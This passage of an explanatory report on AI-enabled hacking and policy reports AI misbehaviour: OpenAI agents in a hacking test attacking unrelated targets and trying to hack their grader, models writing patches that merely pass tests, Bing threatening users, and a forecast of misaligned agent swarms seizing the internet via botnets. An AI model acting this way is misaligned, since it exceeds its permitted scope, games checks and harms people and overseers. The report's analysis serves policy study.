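Hackers also adapt to efforts to stop them, unlike chlorine atoms. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Anthropic has seen hackers switch to open-source models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. The success of the ozone treaty is therefore a poor guide, because nobody was looking for another way to destroy ozone once manufacturers stopped making CFCs.

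### Companies that warn about their own products

Unlike the Ethyl Corporation, which told the public that leaded petrol was safe, AI companies say that their own products may be dangerous. Some critics think they say this out of self-interest.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The cigarette executives decided to ask for more research instead of directly disputing the evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril argues that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe, while AI executives talk up future ones. This makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have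 built.

The article's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about human extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but ChatGPT also appeared during those years and changed many people's minds about what AI could do. Hundreds of academics signed the same warning, and most of them had no AI company to protect. The article is also about extinction, whereas hacking is already one of the documented harms that Kayser-Bril wants politicians to concentrate on.

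Lawson's criticism of AI companies' disaster exercises is more directly about hacking. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing "the day after" a major disaster, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. The companies were also "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson argues that a company's exercise also works as marketing, because the company chooses the story and the audience. He accepts that planning for emergencies is sensible and that some researchers run war games rigorously.

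Such stories can also distract people from other dangers. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) disputes the common view that American officials failed to foresee the September 11 attacks because they lacked imagination. Lawson thinks they had too much imagination, since in the late 1990s they were imagining cyberterrorism and germ warfare, and the hijackers used knives and aeroplanes. He saw some of this himself while working on a database of chemical and biological attacks in 1999. But he does not show that officials who worried less about computers would have worried more about hijackers. Richard Clarke, who warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor", was also among the White House officials who pressed hardest for action against al-Qaeda.

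James Lewis, the think-tank researcher who called cyber catastrophe "entirely imaginary", argues in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that fear of AI is the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and that companies have learned to use such fears to get attention. His list includes the famines predicted in the 1960s and a pundit's claim in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts the pandemic claim as a failure because, he says, COVID-19 killed 7 million. That is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years alone, so the pundit was much less wrong than Lewis suggests. A list of only failed warnings also cannot show how often warnings come true, and a list of only disasters has the same defect.

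Suppose the critics are right that AI companies have a selfish motive to warn of danger. An outsider puts the chance of some danger at 20 per cent, and thinks a company would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should then raise the outsider's estimate to only about 27 per cent. If the company were equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning uninformative without making the danger any less likely. An admission of danger from the Ethyl Corporation in 1925 would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have gone against the company's interests.

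In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If true, this is some evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

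Tests by people who do not sell the models are better evidence than the companies' own tests. The AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy network and decided what counted as success. The institute isn't entirely independent, because it needs the companies' cooperation. Constantin reports, for example, that it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. Government agencies can also gain money and influence from a frightening result. But a failure on Zero Energy would have embarrassed OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 Sol did fail every time.

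Those tests support the companies' claim that their models can break into a corporate network, but neither the institute nor the NCSC has tested the claim that agents could take over the internet. The public still depends heavily on the judgement of people with a commercial interest to assess that second claim.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An AI model that finds software flaws is as useful to a programmer who wants to fix them as to a hacker who wants to exploit them. AI hacking differs in this way from leaded petrol, which did not help anyone treat lead poisoning.

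Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software company can search its code for flaws before it sells the product, while no outsider has a copy. An installed patch closes a flaw to every attacker. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, the number left to exploit should fall. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, says defenders can use AI to make systems harder to break into, to detect and investigate intruders, and to automate the response. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* reports that Richard Horne of the NCSC told the BBC the tools could be a "net positive" if people keep them secure.

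David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, explains why attackers can use AI more freely for now. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) begins with a maxim from Halvar Flake, a security researcher, that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. Chismon's argument, which Martin sets out, has three steps:

1. **An attacker can easily tell what worked.** Either the exploit runs or it does not, and an AI agent can use that result to decide what to try next. A defender who changes a setting and sees no attack may have stopped one, or there may have been none to stop.
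2. **An attacker's mistakes are cheap.** A failed attack can simply be a failed attack. A defender works on systems that people are using, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.
3. **Somebody has to answer for the defender's mistakes.** A person therefore has to weigh each action, which removes much of the speed that made AI attractive.

If an AI agent gets one action in ten wrong, an attacker's agent can try again a second later, but a defender's agent that makes ten changes a day will break something about once a day, and its owner will soon switch it off. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports about new threats. For anything more ambitious, the NCSC's framework lists five things to consider: how far an action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether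 anybody can undo it. Chismon says the problem of making automatic defence safe enough to rely on is still unsolved.

Patching records give some idea of defenders' progress. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports in open-source programs under Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and developers access to Mythos. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger by early November, of which 217, about one in 175, were labelled "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

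The ledger leaves out a lot, so the defenders may not be doing as badly as it suggests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checks VulnCheck's figures and points out that the ledger doesn't record the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Cornelißen thinks some of VulnCheck's criticism is sound and some goes further than the figures support. Other software makers, including the developers of the Linux kernel, have patched at record rates. The ledger mainly shows what happens to smaller projects, where a few volunteers may receive more reports than they can read.

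Some reports also waste the volunteers' time. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, almost eight times the number of fixes. The developers of curl, a program that moves data between computers, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of its findings are real. Both figures could be right if many of the rejected reports described real mistakes that the developers did not consider security flaws.

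AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), security researchers at the password company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else. Few patches passed. The models often blocked one route but left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. The sample was small and difficult, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Still, an exploit has to work only once, while a patch has to work every time without affecting the rest of the program.

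Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI finds for defenders. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 1 per cent of them had led to known attacks by July. By November, VulnCheck had found attacks on two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic. Both rates are below the rough estimate of one in twenty for published flaws in general. But many of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, so hackers have had less time to exploit them. The figures also leave out any flaw that a hacker found with AI and kept secret.

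The benefits will probably be uneven. The NCSC expects a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI and a large number that do not. A bank with security staff on duty overnight may be safer than it was before AI, but a dentist's surgery that last updated its computers in 2022 is almost certainly less safe, because attacking it now takes little enough effort to be worth trying. RUSI adds that if both sides have similar tools, the advantage will shift to whatever people still do better than AI, such as recruiting an insider. The Binance hackers' fake job interview is an example.

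### The warning about more, faster and cheaper attacks

This warning has largely come true. Attacks with AI are faster and cheaper, and have probably become more common since September 2026. The security experts Sabin interviewed disagreed sharply about an internet takeover but generally agreed that AI was making attacks "faster, cheaper and more capable". The NCSC now considers it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals.

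AI hacking meets three of the four conditions for a wrongly dismissed warning reasonably well. Experts described the kinds of attack in advance, they had grounds that others could examine, and the harm happened in roughly the way they described. It only partly meets the fourth, that somebody in charge set the warning aside, because governments repeated the warning while many organisations failed to act on it. The Morris worm is a better precedent than leaded petrol, since in 1988 the people responsible for the software also knew about weaknesses and left them in place.

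The NCSC's 2024 forecast may have been early. The two years it covered ended in January 2026, eight months before the period in which the agency saw a marked rise. Nobody has a count that would show whether AI had already increased the number of attacks by then.

### Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on it the same day. The essay mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test with some of their safeguards off. They attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the program grading them.

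Amodei writes that a group of more capable agents with "a similar level of *misalignment*" (pursuing something other than what their makers intended) could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group "could be capable" of seizing the whole internet through a lasting botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was therefore predicting what agents could be able to do between March and September 2027 if they were still misaligned, without predicting that a takeover would happen.

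A *botnet* is a collection of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices in total, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers, according to *阿莫迪所说的"僵尸网络"到底有多恐怖？* by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026). That is about 0.015 per cent of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices. A botnet a thousand times as large as all four combined would still control only about 15 per cent.

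Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many separate networks using different technology. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and said such predictions skip the steps between the concept and the result. Amodei's supporters usually defend a smaller claim. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, also a security company, said agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to do damage around the world. The NotPetya attack did so through one Ukrainian accounting program and caused about $10 billion in damage, at most a twentieth of what Amodei has in mind.

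Cost is another obstacle, because an AI swarm needs a model and powerful computers, whereas an ordinary botnet runs on its victims' electricity. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can cut the swarm off, and anyone who runs an open-source model has to pay for the computers.

That constraint may be weaker than Lee suggests, because the model does not have to run on every infected device. It could break in from a few servers and leave ordinary malware behind. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy, breaking into a million similar networks would cost $168 million, which a government could afford but most criminals could not. Many devices would cost far less to break into. Mirai, a botnet program from 2016, captured huge numbers of cameras and routers by trying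 64 common combinations of username and password. But a swarm acting without its makers' permission would also have to steal or buy its own computing power, and keep that power while people tried to shut the swarm down.

Some results by 12 September 2027 would strongly support the forecast. For example, agents might build a botnet of hundreds of millions of devices without human help and keep control of it while companies and police tried to remove the agents. A safer demonstration would be a sealed test in which agents took over a large and varied set of networks, held them against a working security team, and obtained their own computing power. Evidence that the newest models still attack targets nobody gave them would support the other half of the forecast.

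If the best models of summer 2027, with their safeguards off, kept failing such a test because defenders found and removed them within hours, that would count against the forecast. Repeated successes against individual company networks would not confirm it, since a takeover also requires spreading across very different systems and surviving the response.

An uneventful year would not prove the forecast wrong. A swarm might have the ability and never use it, or developers might have corrected the misalignment in time. Amodei also published the forecast to persuade companies to slow down. If they do, and September is uneventful, the slowdown may have prevented the harm or the warning may have been a false alarm. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen. Unless his supporters and critics agree on a test before the deadline, both will probably claim to have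 been right.

A literal takeover of the internet by September 2027 looks unlikely on the evidence so far, but a self-spreading attack through a few common products is much more plausible. Researchers at the security company Calif have already used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and spread to the users' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

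## Whether a demonstrated capability should change policy

Nobody will know before September 2027 whether Amodei's forecast was right, and a government that waits to find out has also made a choice. People who think the demonstrations so far justify new measures rely on three premises:

1. A demonstration makes the harm more likely than people had thought.
2. Waiting for the harm would cost more than acting now.
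3. Some available measure would reduce the harm.

### A decision rule with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering a measure that costs 1, in whatever unit it likes. The harm it fears would cost 50, and the measure would avert 40 per cent of that, which is worth 20. If *p* is the probability of the harm without the measure, the measure is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.4 × 50 > 1, which means *p* > 0.05.

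The government should therefore act if it thinks the harm is more than 5 per cent likely.

Suppose officials put the probability of harm at 2 per cent and do nothing. A laboratory then shows an AI model doing what they fear. At 2 per cent, 20 of every 1,000 worlds that look the same to the officials will suffer the harm. If the demonstration succeeds in half of those 20 worlds and in a tenth of the 980 safe ones, success is five times as likely when the danger is real. Officials then see a success in 10 dangerous worlds and 98 safe ones. The probability of harm is now 10 in 108, or about 9 per cent, and they should act.

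Suppose the test was easy, and the model passes it in 60 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 50 per cent of the safe ones. A pass is then only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. It leaves 12 dangerous worlds and 490 safe ones, so the probability of danger is about 2.4 per cent, and the officials should carry on as before. To raise that probability from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, a demonstration has to be about 2.6 times as likely if the danger is real.

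The threshold also depends on the measure:

| Invented measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 0.02 | 4% | 1% |
| Delayed release | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Permanent ban | 10 | 60% | 33% |

At 9 per cent, the reporting rule and the delay are worth their cost, but the ban is not. The reporting rule was already worth its cost at 2 per cent, before anyone demonstrated the capability.

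### Learning by waiting, and losses nobody can undo

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can also wait and learn more. Suppose a year's study would settle whether the danger is real. If it is real, there is a 10 per cent chance that the harm arrives before the study ends. Starting from the 9 per cent (more exactly 0.0926), the expected costs are:

- **Never act:** 0.0926 × 50 = 4.6
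- **Act now:** 1 + 0.0926 × 30 = 3.8
- **Study first, then act if the danger is real:** 0.0926 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 31) = 3.0

Waiting is cheapest here because it usually saves the government from paying for a measure it doesn't need. It is no longer cheapest if the chance of the harm arriving during the study is above about 52 per cent. The calculation is also biased towards waiting, because it assumes that the study is free and conclusive and that the measure will work just as well a year later.

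Some choices cannot be reversed. A developer who keeps a model's weights private this month can publish them next month, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The simple rule leaves out the value of keeping a choice open. It also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, even though the 50 might be deaths in hospitals and the 1 might be a software company's lost sales.

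### From a demonstration to a victim

The first premise is harder to establish for hacking than for a poison, because a capable model does no damage by itself. Somebody has to want to use it, get access to it and find a weak enough target. (A misaligned agent could supply its own motive, but it would still need the other two.)

Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a hostile group gets hold of a suitable model this year, and a 20 per cent chance that such a group chooses a hospital. The demonstration raises the chance they give the model of breaking in from 30 per cent to 90 per cent. The probability of a successful attack then rises from 3 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) to 9 per cent. If good safeguards had cut the chance of access to 1 per cent, the same demonstration would have raised it from 0.06 per cent to 0.18 per cent, which is still very low.

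The difficulty of the test also matters. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of tying safety measures to capability tests, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that most tests use an easier task than the one people fear, because easy tests are quick and cheap. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the feared ability, but a model that passes may lack it too. A pass is therefore weak evidence, like the demonstration that was only 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

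Karnofsky also lists ways a test can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and it may pass because it memorised similar problems in training. Zero Energy was at least hard enough that an earlier model failed it. But it had no security team to get past, so a model would be fairly likely to succeed there even if well-run companies were safe.

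### Marginal risk

Hackers who used AI to break into a hospital might have got in without it. Suppose criminals attack 100 hospitals in an ordinary year. After AI spreads, they attack 130 a year and use AI in 80 of those attacks. The marginal harm is 30 attacks, because the other 50 would have happened without AI. Taking AI away from every criminal would therefore prevent only about 30 attacks, and counting all 80 would overstate the benefit nearly threefold.

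*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) recommends studying every AI risk by comparing AI with existing tools such as search engines. The most direct method is an experiment with a control group. Karnofsky describes an ideal version for biological weapons, in which novices with an AI model and novices without one attempt the same task. Nobody could run it in full, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon, but researchers can substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty. Hacking is easier to study because both groups can attack a copy of a real network without hurting anyone.

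Whether a demonstrated capability should change policy depends on what researchers compare the model with. A developer may compare a new model with the best one already on sale and find that it adds only 5 per cent to the danger. If ten successive models each add 5 per cent, the danger grows by 63 per cent, although no single release looked important. Comparing every model with the tools hackers had in a fixed year, such as 2022, would show the total increase.

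A small marginal risk from AI is a reason not to restrict it, but hospitals still need better security. If criminals were already attacking 100 hospitals a year, better backups and faster patching were worth paying for before AI arrived.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The second premise is about timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can change a new technology's course cheaply but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1922 General Motors could have chosen alcohol over lead with little disruption. By the 1970s oil companies had built their refineries, and carmakers their engines, around leaded petrol.

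The main objection to Collingridge's dilemma is that it exaggerates the difficulty of both predicting harm early and controlling a technology late. A good test can reveal a danger while the technology is still easy to change. Late control can also work, as it did when richer countries replaced most CFCs within about a decade of the Montreal Protocol. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct later, rather than to act early in every case.

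A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon, so a government loses little control over that model by waiting. Once the weights are public, however, no one can withdraw the model, even on the first day. Most damage from hacking is easier to notice and repair than lead poisoning, so the case against waiting is weaker than it was for lead. The case is stronger for stolen secrets and for attacks that could spread faster than anyone can respond.

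### Whether restricting models would help

The third premise requires a measure that works. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against making limits on model release the main defence. They compare such limits with the control of nuclear weapons, where inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium because it is hard to do without. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep the capability scarce would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit access to paid services, then repeat all of this for the next generation of models.

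They also point to encryption software. The US government restricted its export, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan would demand a stronger justification for a measure the more it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay experts to attack and then repair the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward people who report flaws. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that has long found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Fuzzers have been free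 to everyone for years, and defenders made them a standard tool.

But GPT-6.2 Astra, unlike fuzzers, writes exploits and finds its way through networks, and the institute's Zero Energy results came out seven months after the essay. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an earlier transition went badly for a time, when 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites and search engines offline, and that limiting access to the best models might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies and companies to act together, which the US government is not known for doing well. The weaknesses that hackers exploited this autumn had gone unfixed despite years of good advice.

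A head start of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose open models will match a restricted one after five months. A bank with early access that needs three months to repair its serious flaws will be ready in time. A dentist who never installs patches gains only a five-month delay. The small number of fixes in Project Glasswing's ledger suggests that many small software projects would also make little use of the delay. A restriction can leave some defenders worse off. A security firm that is not on the developer's list has to protect its clients without the model, while attackers use a slightly older open model that nobody can withdraw.

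### How much evidence to demand

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, Bommasani and sixteen colleagues proposed a position between strong regulation and none. They wrote that if policymakers choose "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard", and warned that a major law written without a clear understanding of the danger might do more harm than good. They cited American and European rules that applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and said nobody had solid evidence for those thresholds. In the meantime, they wanted more research, more openness from developers, laboratory tests and monitoring of real misuse.

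Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof will systematically miss some dangers. Developers hold much of the information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email can later persuade a jury. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure.

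Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI or software companies that the paper did not disclose. A note later added to the paper says that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but gives no details. The complaint is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it does not show that the paper's argument is wrong.

The two groups are closer on the measures themselves than their papers' titles suggest. The seventeen researchers thought that transparency requirements would help and that a register of capable models might. They wanted further study of which models to cover and how much to disclose, while Casper and colleagues want governments to introduce such rules at once to get the evidence.

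#### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The California report, whose lead writers were Bommasani and Singer, gives more detail on the two industries that Casper and colleagues compare with AI. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found that the death rate was 52 per cent higher among smokers. According to the report, tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their own research confirmed the harm. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. When Congress required a warning on cigarette packets in the mid-1960s, the companies successfully lobbied to keep it to a single line.

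In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide from fuel could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. It gave 25 per cent as a realistic estimate of the rise in carbon dioxide by 2000; the actual rise was about 14 per cent. Exxon's scientists later produced forecasts of global warming, most of which proved accurate. In 1980 the institute published a booklet playing down the climate risk, six months after an engineer told its own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

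Oil is a closer parallel to AI hacking than tobacco, because the oil companies were disputing a forecast based on models, while the tobacco companies were disputing a harm that was already killing smokers. In both cases the companies knew more than the public did, which is a good argument for making developers disclose what they know, but it doesn't justify assuming that anyone who asks for evidence is acting in bad faith. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that the comparison is also limited because some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers themselves.

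S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regret his part in the industry's campaign. Casper and colleagues quote his conclusion that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The two-year limit on the National Academy of Sciences' ozone research shows that "always" is too strong.

#### Predictions and made-up probabilities

The California report counts predictions as evidence, so a regulator who follows it can give weight to a test like Zero Energy before a hospital has to close. But nobody can predict what criminals will do with a new tool as reliably as physicists can predict a nuclear explosion.

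Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) push this objection furthest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with records of similar events, a reliable theory, or a good track record. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for such extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with a strong forecasting record. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. If a policy were worth adopting only when the probability exceeded 5 per cent, the decision to adopt it would depend on which experts policymakers consulted.

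Track records cannot settle whose estimates of rare dangers are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, exaggerating it ten-thousandfold. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

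A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI would increase it. Officials who have no trustworthy probability can still use the decision rule. They can work out the probability above which a measure makes sense, say 5 per cent, and ask whether anybody can defend an estimate clearly above or below it.

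The objection applies to some claims about AI hacking much more than to others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk might be zero and further research could show this. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Criminals' use of AI is not speculative, because it has already happened, and insurers and police have records of similar crimes. A takeover of the internet by misaligned agents is speculative, so the objection applies to a costly measure justified by that risk alone.

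### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is not an excuse for delay. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment limits the principle to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* compares this version with about a dozen other legal wordings. Some critics say the principle allows governments to act on no evidence, citing a declaration by North Sea ministers that called for action even where there is "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". David Gee, who wrote the chapter, replies that there can be evidence of a link even when it falls well short of proof.

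A more serious objection is that precautions carry risks too, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued at length. Withholding a model that finds software flaws may leave hospitals open to attack, and so may releasing it. When both choices could cause serious but uncertain harm, the precautionary principle gives no reason to prefer either.

Gee's answer is to weigh the pros and cons of acting and of not acting, and to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would cost more. He gives examples of how much evidence people already require for different purposes:

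| Strength of evidence | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| 90–99% | Criminal convictions |
| 65–90% | Trade restrictions to protect health |
| 33–65% | Many civil lawsuits |
| 10–33% | Swedish controls on suspect chemicals |
| 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, made the same argument in 1965. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little would be lost if he was wrong. He would replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel at home that they disliked. This is the decision rule without the arithmetic, and it makes precaution more sensible, but the precautionary principle then adds little beyond ruling out the demand for certainty.

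Misreading statistics often leads people back to that demand. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision-making*, warns that when a study finds no statistically significant hazard, people call it "negative" and take it as evidence of safety. Tests of AI can lead to the same mistake. A model that can break into a network on one attempt in ten still has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

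Grandjean also found that scientists do not necessarily study what regulators most need to know. Between 2000 and 2009, environmental journals published thousands of articles on lead. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered a priority for study had 352 mentions in total, and five had none. A government that waits for evidence should therefore check that someone is collecting it.

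### Commitments made in advance

Karnofsky proposes deciding on the response before the demonstration happens. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability (the tripwire), the developer will delay the model's release or development until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get that help and that terrorists could not steal the model's weights.

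An advance commitment lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. People who expect the capability next year think the commitment will soon matter, while those who expect it never to arrive think it will cost only the price of some tests. Bommasani and colleagues wanted something similar, a "blueprint" that would match possible capabilities and harms to policy responses. Committing in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a profitable model, that the danger is less serious than it had thought.

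The main objection is that the company may break or rewrite the commitment. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards large profits, and thinks regulation will eventually have to back them. Even then, careful developers might comply while careless ones went ahead. He suggests an escape clause that would free a developer from its promise if a rival without such a promise was close to building a more capable model. That is reasonable for each developer, but if several of them have the clause, one such rival could free them all from their promises.

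Tests can also never prove that a model lacks a capability. As a partial remedy, Karnofsky proposes starting protections when a model gets close to the tripwire.

A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that the triggers people would have set in 2020 have already been met, including an AI that appears to deceive its makers. It proposes that companies now do what they would have promised then, and pause. The post is a useful reminder that people get used to things that once alarmed them, as NASA did with its scorched seals. But anyone writing a list of triggers today knows which ones the models have already met, and hindsight makes it easy to believe that experts in 2020 would have chosen the same list.

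Karnofsky says that such commitments suit dangers that people can prevent better than those that build up through many smaller incidents. In hacking, they are therefore better suited to a sudden attack by a new model than to thousands of cheap break-ins with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The break-ins are the part of the warning that has largely come true.

### Gathering information and restricting models

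Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a danger can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because such a rule will improve that understanding.

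They list 15 measures of this kind. Developers would register their most capable models with the government, report on risks and serious incidents, let outsiders assess the models, and document their security. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which would give each company a reason not to have the worst.

The invented numbers show why such measures need less justification. A free and conclusive study reduced the expected cost from 3.8 to 3.0, so it would have been worth paying up to about 0.7 for the study. Real studies are less conclusive and so worth less, but many reporting rules are cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions, support incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and early warning systems, because these help whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous. They note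 that little is known about how attackers use AI in practice. One well-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it leaves out incidents that journalists miss.

Opponents say that the paperwork would burden developers and that disclosure rules would lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, though that is less reassuring for small companies. They add that if disclosure did lead to restrictions, it would be because the facts had persuaded people. That is a good answer if lawmakers have to pass any restriction separately, but it is weaker if the same law lets an official stop a release, because requiring a developer to test a model and wait for approval is already a restriction.

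Collecting information can also become a substitute for action, as when a regulator gathers reports for years without deciding what would make it act. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network helps anyone who wants to repeat the attack, so regulators may need to see details that the public should not.

A restriction needs a stronger case: a demonstration against realistic defences, a sizeable marginal risk, and some reason to think that attackers could not just switch to another model. Governments can make a restriction easier to justify by limiting the harm it would do if they are wrong. A three-month delay while hospitals and software makers repair the flaws a model has found does less harm than a ban, and a published end date obliges officials to re-examine the evidence before extending the delay.

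## What companies and governments changed

The demonstrations of 2026 changed what AI companies and governments did, but most of the changes lasted only weeks or months, and few had the force of law. Anthropic kept its best hacking model from the public for nine weeks. The US government's strongest measure, an order restricting two Anthropic models, lasted 18 days. Most of the laws on advanced AI date from 2025 or earlier, before any model had completed an attack on a whole simulated network.

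These were the main responses in 2026, apart from legislation:

| Date | Response | Trigger | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected defenders | Demonstrated capability | No |
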